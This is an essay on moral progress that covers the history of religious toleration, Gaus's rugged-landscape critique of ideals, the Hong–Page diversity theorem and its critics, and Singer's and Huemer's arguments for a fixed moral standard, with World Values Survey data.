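The negotiators of 1648 added Calvinists to the recognised faiths and made 1624 the standard year. Broadly, a church that had held public services in a place in that year could go on doing so, even if the local prince later changed his religion. When religious questions came before the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants met separately and had to reach an agreement, so neither could outvote the other. These rules could work even if nobody approved of toleration. In Rawls's terms the peace was still a modus vivendi, but the negotiators had protected it against two of the events most likely to upset it, a prince's conversion and a lost vote. The settlement had gaps. The archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants from his territory in the 1730s, but the Empire did not have another general war of religion.

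Dutch practice was more lenient than Dutch law. The provinces that rebelled against Spain had agreed in 1579 that nobody should be persecuted for their religion, but they soon gave the Calvinist church a privileged position and banned Catholic services. Catholics met instead in churches hidden behind the fronts of ordinary houses. Their neighbours knew about these churches, and Catholics often paid local officials to leave them alone. Jews in Amsterdam opened a large synagogue in 1675, although most guilds refused to admit them. Dutch Calvinists lived for two centuries beside people whose religion they thought was wrong, without ever declaring that they approved, before Catholics and Jews gained legal equality in the 1790s.

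### Why toleration lasted in England

The English Act of 1689 gave minorities fewer rights on paper than the Edict of Nantes had. Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, could worship freely but had no courts or fortresses of their own, and only Anglicans could hold public office. Yet Parliament never revoked the Act. Dissenters got around the ban on office by occasionally attending Anglican services, and officials mostly left Catholics alone. Parliament allowed Catholics to worship legally in 1791, opened public office to Dissenters in 1828 and let Catholics sit in Parliament in 1829, despite strong public opposition.

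Dees argues that elections, trade and group self-government can strengthen toleration once enough people believe in it, but could not have started it in England. Elections help a minority only if the majority is willing to listen, and in the 1670s popular pressure made life worse for English Catholics. Trade brings people of different faiths together, as Voltaire observed of the London stock exchange, but customers can also punish a tolerant business. In the segregated American South, a white restaurant owner who served black customers would have lost his white ones. Group self-government kept the peace among religions in the Ottoman Empire for centuries, but Christians and Jews had to accept a lower rank.

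Dees puts more weight on unplanned circumstances. The English had seen toleration fail in France and succeed in the Netherlands. William III, who came from the Netherlands to take the throne, supported toleration, as did most of his successors. The civil wars had left so many sects that almost everyone needed some tolerance from others. The Act also covered only Protestants, whose differences seemed small beside the threat from Louis XIV and the Catholic supporters of the deposed James II. Anglicans and Dissenters learned to trust each other partly by opposing Catholics together, which is why Dees writes that English toleration had "at its very core a worm of intolerance".

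With only two countries to compare and at least five differences between them, nobody can say which circumstances were necessary. The most troubling circumstance is the common enemy, because it suggests that people may include one group by uniting against another. Dees replies that a shared heritage, or eventually toleration itself, can take the enemy's place. Britain's later history gives him some support, although English Catholics had to wait 140 years.

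In the American colonies, religious toleration depended greatly on who was in power. The Puritans of Massachusetts had left England to worship in their own way, but they banished the minister Roger Williams and hanged Quakers who returned after banishment. Maryland's Catholic founders protected their fellow Christians by law, but after Protestants took control, Catholics lost the right to worship in public. Williams founded Providence in 1636, and Rhode Island's royal charter of 1663 protected people of differing religious opinions. In 1790 George Washington assured the Jews of Newport that toleration was no longer an indulgence granted by one class of people to another. He was describing a right, which is close to Rawls's idea of a principle that people hold for its own sake. The right still had limits, as Massachusetts supported churches from taxes until 1833, and in 1883 federal officials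 made it an offence for Native Americans to hold some of their ceremonies.

### Thin morality and the quilt

People who disagree about salvation may still recognise each other's complaints. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Michael Walzer recalls watching on television as marchers in Prague in 1989 carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, although he knew little about Czech ideas of a good society. Walzer calls a morality "thin" if it includes little more than demands that people almost everywhere would understand. A "thick" morality is the full set of values that a community lives by, including its ideas about how to share out work, honour or medical care.

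Walzer thinks people first grow up with a thick morality, full of their own culture's details, and discover the thin morality they share with outsiders when they meet them in a crisis. Leibo and colleagues add a difficulty, which they trace to the philosopher Richard Rorty. Someone who reasons in the vocabulary of their own culture can't tell whether a given judgment rests on shared principles or local ones. For example, a sixteenth-century Catholic might have assumed that any decent person would want heresy stopped.

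Thin morality explains how a truce is possible, since Catholics and Huguenots both understood what was wrong with having their own families killed. It explains less about the rules that follow a truce, because the dispute over who could worship in which town was a matter of thick morality. Their shared faith made that dispute more bitter.

Rorty compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to seeing something true and deep more clearly. Leibo and colleagues use the image in a proposal about AI. Rorty hoped to join hostile groups through many small things they had in common, without first getting them to agree on one large thing such as their shared humanity. The French towns with shared cemeteries and the Amsterdam neighbours who pretended not to notice a church fit this description well.

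The image of society as a quilt gives less guidance about which societies are better. A shared fear of Catholics united English Protestants. To say that Britain improved when it admitted Catholics to Parliament in 1829, one has to assume that including more people is better, other things being equal. Rorty believed this, but he offered it as a hope rather than a truth he had discovered. A defender of fixed principles would say he was still relying on one.

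### Nagel's two kinds of moral progress

Nagel, a moral realist, accepts part of each view because he thinks some moral reasons were always accessible to people and others were not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel thinks people need only some ordinary abilities to see that slavery is wrong. They have to recognise that reasons apply equally to themselves and to others, resent it when others ignore those reasons, accept the same complaint against themselves, and feel something like guilt. The ancient Greeks could do all this. Cottingham, in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, quotes Nagel's remark that it is hard to believe they had no sense of "something sickening about slavery".

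Freedom of religion, by contrast, depends in Nagel's view on modern ideas about legitimate government. O'Grady, in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, & Moral Progress*, reports his example of someone who lacked those ideas: Thomas More, the English statesman and scholar who fiercely persecuted heretics in the early sixteenth century. More was learned and in other ways humane, but in Nagel's view the liberal conception of freedom was "out of reach" for him.

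Nagel leaves some doubt about whether the moral truth changed or only people's access to it. Setiya (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, reads him as holding that such truths become true at a particular time, with a footnote that considers the alternative, and wonders what is at stake in the choice. The practical result for a fixed set of values is much the same. A correct list written in 1500 would have omitted religious freedom if it was not yet a valid demand, and people would have left it out anyway if it was valid but nobody could have understood it.

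O'Grady questions how Nagel decides which moral reasons were available to people. She argues that the new moral reasons developed together with the new political ideas, rather than being made possible by them afterwards, because some people reasoned their way past the customs of their time.

More himself is an awkward example. In *Utopia* (1516) he described an imaginary island whose founder let people follow the religion they chose and win converts only by peaceful argument. About fifteen years later, as Lord Chancellor, he helped send heretics to the stake. He could evidently imagine toleration, whatever he thought of it as a policy for England. Nagel could reply that More's islanders had only a king's permission, which is a different idea from a right that limits the king.

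### Was toleration a new value?

People were defending toleration long before these settlements. Around the year 212, the Christian writer Tertullian told a Roman governor that everyone should be free to worship as they thought right, and that forced religion is not religion. In 1554, after the Calvinist authorities in Geneva had burned a man for heresy, Sebastian Castellio argued that killing heretics went against Christ's mercy. Williams based his case on the Bible and extended it to Jews, Muslims and pagans. In 1657, settlers at Flushing protested against the New Netherland governor's ban on Quaker meetings by citing the rule that people should treat others as they wish to be treated.

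Pierre Bayle, a Huguenot refugee in Rotterdam, gave the most careful argument of this kind in 1686, the year after the revocation. Persecutors relied on a line in the Gospel of Luke, "compel them to come in". Bayle pointed out that every church believes itself to be the true one, so if the true church may use force, all of them will. People could not reasonably ask others to accept a rule that they themselves would reject in the others' place. Forst, in *Political Liberalism*, credits Bayle with identifying the problem that Rawls took up three centuries later. All these writers argued for toleration from values that their opponents also professed, such as charity, sincerity in faith and fairness.

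The case for a new value starts from how little these arguments achieved. Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western church, at first opposed the use of force against Christian dissenters. By 408, when emperors were enforcing his church's position, he had changed his mind and was citing the same line from Luke to defend coercion. Early Christians had plenty of reasons for toleration when they were weak, but their successors found reasons against it after gaining power. In the seventeenth century, when John Locke argued that force can't produce sincere belief, the clergyman Jonas Proast replied that it can at least make people listen to the arguments for the true religion. Dees does not think Proast was irrational or even wrong about this, and doubts that anyone could have argued the French out of their views without assuming what they denied.

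Part of the disagreement was factual. Catholics and Huguenots both thought that a state with two religions could not hold together, and the Dutch Republic showed that it could. Someone who opposed toleration only for that reason could change sides without changing any of their values. But Dutch prosperity was not evidence against the belief that tolerating heresy would lead to people's damnation.

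The answer also depends on what people mean by toleration. Refraining from persecution was an old idea, and anyone who took the Golden Rule seriously could have reached it. The evidence that toleration was a new idea is stronger if it means an equal right that no ruler may withdraw. Even so, people could conceive of such a right before their institutions recognized it. In 1647, during the English Civil War, radicals known as the Levellers proposed a constitution based on the people's consent, under which the government would have no power to compel worship. But the Levellers wrote after a century of religious conflict and during a revolt against the king, so Nagel may still be right that people in More's day would have found the proposal hard to understand.

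Most people who came to accept toleration had probably always wanted peace and came to rank it above the victory of their own church, without acquiring any new value. A fixed principle of fairness could have supported that change at any time, as Bayle's argument did. But the settlement of 1648 would have counted as a moral decline under a fixed list of values from 1550 that ranked the true faith above civil peace. Pope Innocent X did condemn the settlement for its concessions to Protestants.

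## Why trying many practices helps even when the standard is fixed

People with a fixed standard still have to experiment if they don't know which practices meet it. Doctors have always wanted fever treatments to cure the patient, for example, but they have to test drugs to find out which ones do. So the fact that communities have tried many ways of organising work and worship, dropped some and copied others from their neighbours doesn't show that they lacked a fixed standard.

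### One standard, eight arrangements

Suppose a village can organise its work in eight ways, ordered in a row so that each differs from the next by one rule. Each arrangement has a score under a fixed standard, but villagers learn a score only by trying the arrangement or by watching others live under it.

| Arrangement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
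| Score | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 |

A village that starts with the first arrangement tries the second and prefers it. It then tries the third, finds it worse and goes back. If it moves only to a better neighbouring arrangement, it will stay forever at the second, which scores 5, because reaching anything higher means passing through the third and fourth, which score 4 and 2. A village that starts with the fifth arrangement moves to the sixth, which scores 9. Both villages apply the same standard with the same care, and end up with different practices only because they started in different places. If people from the first village then see the sixth arrangement at work and copy it, they reach 9 as well.

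More villages make success likelier. Suppose each village keeps moving to the better of its neighbours until neither improves on what it has. Villages that start with one of the first three arrangements finish at 5, and the other five starting points lead to 9. If *n* villages start at random and then all copy the most successful one, they reach 9 unless every one of them started among the first three. Their chance of success is therefore

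1 − (3/8)ⁿ,

which comes to 62.5 per cent for a single village, 86 per cent for two and more than 99 per cent for five.

A historian of these villages would find different customs, dead ends and a late wave of copying, even though the standard never changed. But villages could also copy one another out of fashion or fear, without any fixed standard, so this record is not evidence for or against one.

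Variety helps the villagers only because they don't know all eight scores in advance. Real communities often can't tell how well a practice would meet their standard either, partly because of the practices they already have. Buchanan and Powell point out that when a society denies women all but the most basic education, women have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience then seems to confirm that they are incapable. People there would underrate equal schooling even if their standard were faultless. Sauer thinks people who experiment with new ways of living help correct such mistakes by showing others that they can live without rules they had thought inevitable.

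Sauer also compares moral norms and values to headlights, which light up only a short stretch of road but let a driver make the whole trip. The comparison works if the road climbs steadily, but the first village, which can also see one step ahead, stops at 5.

Copying has limits even when the standard is fixed. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a study of how firms learn from one another, treats a practice's value as depending on what else the adopter does, a variation it calls "option diversity." Likewise, a village that borrowed one rule from the sixth arrangement and kept the rest of its own could end up worse off. And once every village has copied the sixth arrangement, nobody is left to show how the other arrangements would work if a drought or a new crop changed people's circumstances.

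### Gaus's case against aiming at an ideal

The philosopher Gerald Gaus used a problem of this kind to criticise political ideals in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) and restated the argument in a reply to his commentators (Gaus 2018). He took the idea of a "rugged landscape" from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose model has *N* genes that each interact with *K* others. If *K* is 0, each gene adds to an organism's fitness independently, so a series of small improvements leads to the fittest organism. If every gene interacts with every other, changing one can raise or lower fitness by any amount, and the landscape has many local peaks, like the 5 in the village example. Gaus replaces genes with institutions and fitness with justice.

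His own example builds on one by the social scientist Scott Page. A society makes decisions about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote. That allows 81 possible societies, and ten areas of decision would allow 59,049. A reformer might want votes on everything except private goods.

| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
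|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| First reform | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Second reform | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

The first reform makes society more like the ideal but less just, because rich people can dominate the vote while the market still sets incomes. The second makes society more just immediately, but it builds up a class of powerful officials, which leads away from self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues that reformers are almost certain to face it as the number of interacting institutions grows.

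The reformer might accept a temporary loss to reach the ideal, but Gaus doubts that anyone who can't predict how the intermediate societies would work can be sure the ideal deserves its score of 100. As people get closer to the ideal, he writes, "it changes before our eyes". He cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that real institutions consist of many interdependent rules, so changing one can produce a very different outcome.

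Gaus's argument is a good reason not to sacrifice present justice to a blueprint for a distant society. It counts more against a fixed list of particular institutions than against a fixed principle, because the reformer in his example uses one standard of justice to reach the scores of 40, 50 and 60. The reformer's estimates for distant societies are unreliable, but people can improve such estimates by trying nearby reforms and watching other societies try different ones.

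The conflict also depends on how people group societies. Gaus notes that someone else might see the second reform as a step towards the ideal, with a vote on public goods to follow, and would then face no dilemma.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Gaus took this point about grouping from Page's work with the economist Lu Hong. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, calls a person's way of representing the possible solutions a "perspective" and their method of searching them a "heuristic". Someone who sorted the eight village arrangements by who owns the tools, for example, might put the sixth next to the second. A village at 5 could then move directly to 9. A group gets stuck only at a solution that none of its members can improve.

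Hong and Page tested the idea with a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated solver had three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places clockwise, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher value. In a group, each solver took over where the previous one had stopped. Hong and Page compared groups of the best individual solvers with groups picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

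| Group size and longest jump allowed | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, 12 places | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, 12 places | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, 20 places | 93.52 | 96.08 |

They then proved a theorem that assumes everyone values solutions in the same way and one solution is best. It also assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, but none can reach the best one from every starting point. Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, the theorem assumes another can find an improvement. The last assumption is that one solver has a higher average score than all the rest. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N* such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best *N*₁ from a pool of *N*.

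Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a simple example. Four solutions are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Solver A can improve the first to the second and the third to the fourth, and averages ¾ over the four starting points. Solver B can only improve the second to the third, and averages 11/16. Starting from the first solution, A alone stops at the second, but A and B taking turns reach the fourth. A large random group will almost certainly include both. But in a big enough pool, the top *N*₁ solvers are all copies of A, so together they still stop at the second solution.

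### What the critics showed

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 paper by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two middling solutions have the same value. Solvers who get stuck at one can only pass the problem to someone who moves it to the other, so the group never finds the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson objects that its assumptions already guarantee that the whole group can solve the problem and the best member can't. The copies also make the theorem hard to apply, since an employer with six applicants can't hire fifty duplicates of the best one.

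In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn replies that Thompson's objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. He proposes a simple rule for breaking ties. Romaniega answers that such a rule only chooses between the two middling solutions and never leads to the best one. The theorem does hold if somebody can always find a strictly better solution, but Thompson and Romaniega are right that its conclusion is then hardly surprising.

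The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so it has to be assessed separately. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves computer searches. As evidence, she built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than typical random groups. In a 2019 reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer measures of diversity.

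The two groups that Thompson printed from one of her runs support Singer. The ten best solvers had only ten different jumps between them, and three of them used the same three jumps in different orders. The ten random solvers had 19 of the 20 possible jumps, so there were fewer places where all of them would get stuck. Hong and Page's measure of diversity doesn't reflect this, because it counts a solver with jumps of 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with jumps of 9, 5 and 6, although the two get stuck at the same points. A group could have the maximum score and still use only half the possible jumps.

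This explains one result in an artificial problem, and generalising from it would be rash. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's work and found that their models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson from the result, that choosing the best individuals does not by definition produce the best team, even though it does for a relay race. According to the review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), groups perform better as they become more diverse up to a point, after which they do worse.

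The assumption that nobody ever makes things worse is the least realistic one for moral history. Communities have often copied harmful practices, as clans in southern Somalia did when they took up infibulation. Romaniega shows that if just one member of a very diverse group makes just one solution worse, the group can keep returning to the same solutions, while a less diverse group whose members make no such mistakes always succeeds.

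None of this affects the village example, which doesn't compare diversity with ability. It requires only that villages start in different places and that people recognise a better arrangement when they see one.

### Different perspectives and different values

In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), the philosopher Ryan Muldoon argues that people sort the social world into different categories, so each group notices only some of its features. He wants groups to bargain over changes without first agreeing on one description of society. Suppose three groups all want to reform land ownership, and one also wants to change the schools, another the courts and the third inheritance law. Each group has proposed two changes, but a bargain that satisfies all three groups makes four. Such a bargain could move a society off a local peak even though nobody had planned so large a step.

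It could also end up worse, since nobody assessed the four changes together. And each group has to tolerate reforms whose purpose it can't see. *The Paradox of Diversity* (2018) notes that research has found diverse groups to be more capable at many tasks, but also that diversity causes considerable social discomfort.

Muldoon's groups may differ in what they notice and still want similar things. But communities with different values don't share one landscape. Suppose people in the first village care so much about running their own households that they score the second arrangement at 8 and the sixth at 5. They will refuse to copy the sixth, and visitors from the other village will think they are stuck, though by their own standard they aren't. More experiments could correct either side's mistakes about how the arrangements work, but they couldn't settle a disagreement about how much independence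 is worth.

Romaniega raises this problem for political uses of the theorem, which assumes a single scale of value. As he interprets Rawls, reasonable people may score societies differently and still agree on which is best. Gaus doubts that they would agree even on that.

But communities can learn from each other with less agreement than the theorem requires. To copy the sixth arrangement, people in the second need only agree that it is better than their own, and can disagree about the other six. That much agreement seems realistic where a practice causes hunger or early death, since people with very different values count those as harms.

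People with a very different outlook may have the most to teach, but they are also the hardest to understand. Gaus calls this the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. An evangelical Christian and a radical atheist may dismiss each other completely. But the evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist, so an idea can travel between people who would never discuss it with each other. So Gaus thinks it would be a mistake for people to divide into like-minded communities. This kind of chain probably works better for discoveries about how practices turn out than for new values, because each person passes on only what made sense to them.

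### When experience changes the scores

The example changes if people living under the sixth arrangement come to value something the original scores left out, such as having a say in how they work. The seventh arrangement offers more of it, so they rescore the seventh from 7 to 11, while the sixth stays at 9. Moving to the seventh is then a decline from 9 to 7 by the old scores but progress from 9 to 11 by the new ones.

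A historian who knew only the order of the practices couldn't tell whether people had changed their standard or had learned that the seventh arrangement served the old one better than they had thought, though other evidence could help.

| Evidence | If people learned more about the practices | If people changed their standard |
|---|---|---|
| What came before the change of mind | News of how the seventh arrangement worked | Life under the sixth, with no news of the seventh |
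| What opponents disputed | The facts | The importance of having a say |
| Well-informed outsiders who had never lived under the sixth | Mostly came to agree | Often still disagreed |
| Judgments of other familiar practices | Mostly stayed the same | Changed wherever people had little say |

The last row is especially useful because people already know how familiar practices work. If they suddenly condemn one without having learned anything new about it, their standard has probably changed. Buchanan and Powell imagine such a change. Britain abolished slavery without a civil war, whereas about 700,000 combatants died in the American Civil War. If peaceful reform became common enough, they suggest, people might stop counting a change as progress if achieving it had serious moral costs. People would then judge past reforms differently without having learned anything new about them.

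Real cases are often mixed. In the disputes over free labour and toleration, some people learned new facts and others changed their priorities. But even clear evidence that people changed their standard would not show that they improved it, because they may just have grown used to their way of life. Buchanan and Powell recall a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, in which an affectionate grandmother in France before the Revolution reports with approval that the authorities broke the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. Her long experience of aristocratic rule had not made her a better judge of it. Buchanan and Powell trust judgments of progress more when people have good information, know about alternatives, guard against predictable biases and hear from those an arrangement harms.

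Even under those conditions, the new score would have two possible interpretations. People may have created a new value, or it may be that having a say always mattered and the old scores should have included it. Their letters, petitions and votes could be the same in both cases.

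## The case for one unchanging standard

Some philosophers think that people who came to condemn slavery, or to demand freedom of worship, recognised something that had mattered all along. Peter Singer bases this view on the way people give one another reasons. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues for it on the grounds that societies all over the world have moved towards similar values.

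### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer begins with small groups whose members had to justify their conduct to one another. Someone who took the largest share of the meat could not satisfy the others by saying "because I want it." She needed a reason they could accept, such as having a child to feed, and that reason would also hold for anyone else with a child. People who had learned to argue this way could then ask why a stranger's hunger should count for less than a neighbour's. If they found no relevant difference, consistency required them to give the stranger's interests equal weight. Singer extends the argument to animals.

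Singer's principle is that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. It does not require identical treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting. Suppose 100 villagers want to dam a river and would each gain 2 units of well-being. Fifty people downstream would each lose 5, and 200 animals would each lose 1. If the villagers count only themselves, the dam brings a net gain of 200 units. With the same method of weighing, the total falls to −50 if they include the people downstream, and to −250 if they include the animals too. For Singer, −250 was the correct answer from the start, and villagers who stopped at 200 had misapplied the principle.

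Arguments from consistency are common in everyday life. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, borrows the example of a dog owner who eats meat and finds dog fighting abhorrent. A vegetarian friend asks him what makes factory farming any better. He has to find a relevant difference or change his mind about one of them. Hopster thinks that similar arguments helped campaigners who demanded equal rights for people of every race and sex.

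But consistency doesn't determine which judgment a person should give up. According to Hopster, Huemer objects to Singer that "membership of my tribe makes no moral difference" is not a truth of logic. Someone can hold without contradiction that it does make a difference, much as most people think they owe more to their own children than to other people's. People can also become consistent by treating more people badly. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery was good for labourers of any race.

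Some moral improvements don't widen the circle of those whose interests count. The end of duelling, for example, protected men who already had full moral standing. Singer can still condemn duelling, because a man's interest in staying alive outweighs his interest in answering an insult. But people who agree about whose interests count can still disagree about how much each interest weighs.

Singer's principle is therefore a serious candidate for a fixed standard, and people could use it to assess practices that nobody has tried yet. But his argument doesn't show that everyone who reasons well must accept the principle.

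### Huemer's argument from history

Huemer, a moral realist, thinks people know some moral truths by intuition, in roughly the way they know basic truths of mathematics. By "liberal" values he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Most conservatives today are liberals in this sense. Huemer's argument runs as follows:

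1. Over the past few centuries, many societies have moved in a liberal direction on slavery, torture, war, democracy and the position of women.
2. These changes hang together, because all of them fit the idea of equal respect for persons.
3. A movement that keeps one direction for centuries, on many issues and in nearly every country, is not random and needs an explanation.
4. Genes, unguided cultural change and economic interests explain it poorly.
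5. It makes sense if people are gradually coming to see moral truths.
6. So there probably are moral truths, and liberal values are closer to them than the values they replaced.

| Subject | Evidence for a liberal trend | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Other people caused an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in small-scale societies, far more than in twentieth-century Europe and America | The comparison uses seven living societies and sixteen archaeological sites |
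| Torture | European states and most others gave up torture as a lawful method of investigation within about 400 years | Some governments still torture people illegally |
| Slavery | Every country has now outlawed it, most of them in the past 200 years | The dates cover 49 selected countries, and illegal slavery continues |
| Women's vote | Women could vote in few countries before about 1920 and can now vote in almost all | A right to vote is compatible with inequality elsewhere |
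| Democracy | No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half were by 2011 | Data are sparse before 1900 and leave out very small countries |

Huemer also reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. This twelvefold fall is large, though much smaller than the fiftyfold fall in other estimates.

Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but immigration is one. In 1870, most foreigners could settle in the United States without permission, and today border guards stop them by force. Hopster accepts that there is a trend to explain, but suspects that it partly reflects which examples people select and their Western point of view. Huemer's claim is also more ambitious than most current ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent writers tend to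 defend only a modest idea of progress as possible, open-ended, local and non-linear.

### How a moral truth could explain a change in the law

Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery can help explain its abolition, even though injustice can't cause anyone to vote for abolition. Facts about numbers don't cause anything either, yet people have reliable ways of learning them. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, then people will probably come to see that it is. Since they tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, abolition was predictable.

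His account of why moral beliefs become more accurate doesn't require anyone to be very wise. Emotion, self-interest and upbringing distort everyone's judgment, and few people can accept an idea that is far from what their neighbours believe. But some people's moral views are slightly more accurate than those around them. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for toleration among believers but refused it to atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Once people had accepted toleration of other religions, reformers found it easier to include atheists. Small corrections like this can add up over centuries.

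The account is weakest on who makes the corrections. Huemer expects reformers to be more rational than their opponents and to have influential jobs, as writers, professors and political leaders do. Hopster objects that moral change has mostly come from groups demanding what they were owed, and that a society's views tend to change when people it had excluded join the discussion. The history of slavery supports him. Aristotle defended wars to capture slaves, while people who ran away from plantations could easily see that slavery was wrong. But a realist can accept Hopster's point, because those who suffer a wrong may be the first to recognise it.

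### Were the societies independent witnesses?

Agreement between societies is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose each of twenty societies is equally likely to become more or less liberal on some issue. If they all decide independently, the chance that all twenty become more liberal is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If two decide independently and the other eighteen copy them whenever those two agree, the chance is (1/2)², or one in four.

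Hopster thinks the history is closer to copying than to independent discovery. The American Revolution influenced the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations in 1948, so their support for it does not count as dozens of separate discoveries. The issues were also connected. Opponents of slavery often had to oppose racism too, and campaigners for women's equality and for racial equality both appealed to rights.

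A realist can answer that scientific beliefs also spread by copying. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old learned it from somebody else and could not explain how scientists worked it out. Huemer argues that their belief still counts as knowledge because their society used a reliable method to reach it. He thinks the same of the belief that slavery is wrong, which most people today learned as children.

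This answer shows that people can know something they copied, but it doesn't restore the evidence lost to copying. Geologists can test a method of dating rocks against other methods, but Huemer offers the agreement between societies as the evidence that moral learning is reliable. If most of that agreement comes from copying, he has much less evidence than he would if each society had reached its view independently.

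Copying also doesn't explain why liberal ideas spread further than their rivals. Hopster argues that the experience of Nazi rule turned many Europeans towards human rights, and that Western governments promoted liberal values during and after their rivalry with the Soviet Union. If he is right, a different consensus might have emerged had the war ended differently in 1945. A realist has to say that people would eventually have corrected it, which nobody can check.

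### Wealth and power

Societies may also have changed in the same way because they went through similar developments, among which Hopster lists rising wealth, better health care, industrialization and faster communication. People in trading, industrial countries have to cooperate with many strangers, and norms of equal treatment make this easier. Similar problems often have similar solutions, so he expects some agreement whether or not there are moral truths.

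Huemer objects that this kind of explanation requires too many coincidences. Industry might have made slavery unprofitable, but it is less obvious why it would also make war seem less glorious or torture less useful. He adds that the rich aristocrats of the past were not liberal. Huemer and Hopster agree that genetic change is far too slow to explain why Americans turned against racial segregation in the 1960s.

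The example of the aristocrats is weaker than it looks because they were rich people in poor and dangerous societies, and their wealth depended on controlling other people's labour. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that when most people in a society feel secure, they care less about obedience to the group and more about choosing how to live. Welzel adds that these "emancipative" values then strengthen democracy. If so, security could be a common cause of several of Huemer's trends.

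Huemer's discussion of empire shows how easily moral and practical explanations get mixed. He says Britain gave up its colonies more because the British had a conscience than because they lacked power. But Britain was also deeply in debt after the Second World War, and in the 1950s it detained tens of thousands of people in Kenya while trying to keep control there.

Liberal values would not be mistaken just because wealth and trade explain them. Prosperity also gave people the time and equipment to do astronomy, and that does not make astronomy's findings false. Some realists could even welcome Hopster's explanation. If valid moral rules are those that everyone has a long-term interest in following, people who trade with strangers have good reason to discover them and need no special intuition to do so. However, such rules mainly protect those who can return a favour, and give little protection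 to animals and future generations.

Security might have made people more tolerant whether or not tolerance was right, which is a problem for Huemer. His best evidence would be cases in which people adopted liberal values against their own interests. Britain's abolition of its profitable slave trade may be one, but few cases are as clear, and even that one has other possible explanations.

### Forty years of surveys

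Inglehart and Welzel drew much of their evidence from the World Values Survey, which has collected answers from national samples on family, religion, politics and morality since 1981. Between 1981 and 2022, the answers from different countries became less alike, which is not what we would expect if people everywhere were converging on the same values.

The comparison covers 406,185 people in 76 countries and 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. For 27 of the 40 questions, the countries' average answers tended to spread further apart from round to round. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Averages in Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved towards emancipative values, while those in Asia and Africa stayed much the same.

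| Question | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | Australia: 39% yes, later 18% | Pakistan: 32% yes, later 49% | From 7 points to 31 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 = never, 1 = always) | Canada: 0.49, later 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29, later 0.44 | From 0.20 to 0.30 |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions, which counts against convergence. Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction at different speeds. Huemer could say that Hong Kong is following a similar path some years behind Canada, but the survey can't yet show whether it will catch up.

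The figures are also hard to explain by wealth alone. Average income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose much more in Canada. Rich countries tend to share values, but neighbouring countries' values have also become more alike, so local history and religion probably affect how people's values change as they become more secure.

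Forty years is a short time beside the centuries in Huemer's argument, and the divergence slowed in the later rounds. Countries diverged most on questions about sex, family and death. None of the 40 questions is about whether slavery should be legal, and governments have not split over that. The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for a few extreme wrongs and weak for the rest of the liberal outlook. Agreement isn't obviously growing within countries either. The survey shows no general trend, and in the United States political views moved further apart between 1988 and 2024. The survey's eighth round, dated 2024 to 2026, should show whether the gap between countries is still growing.

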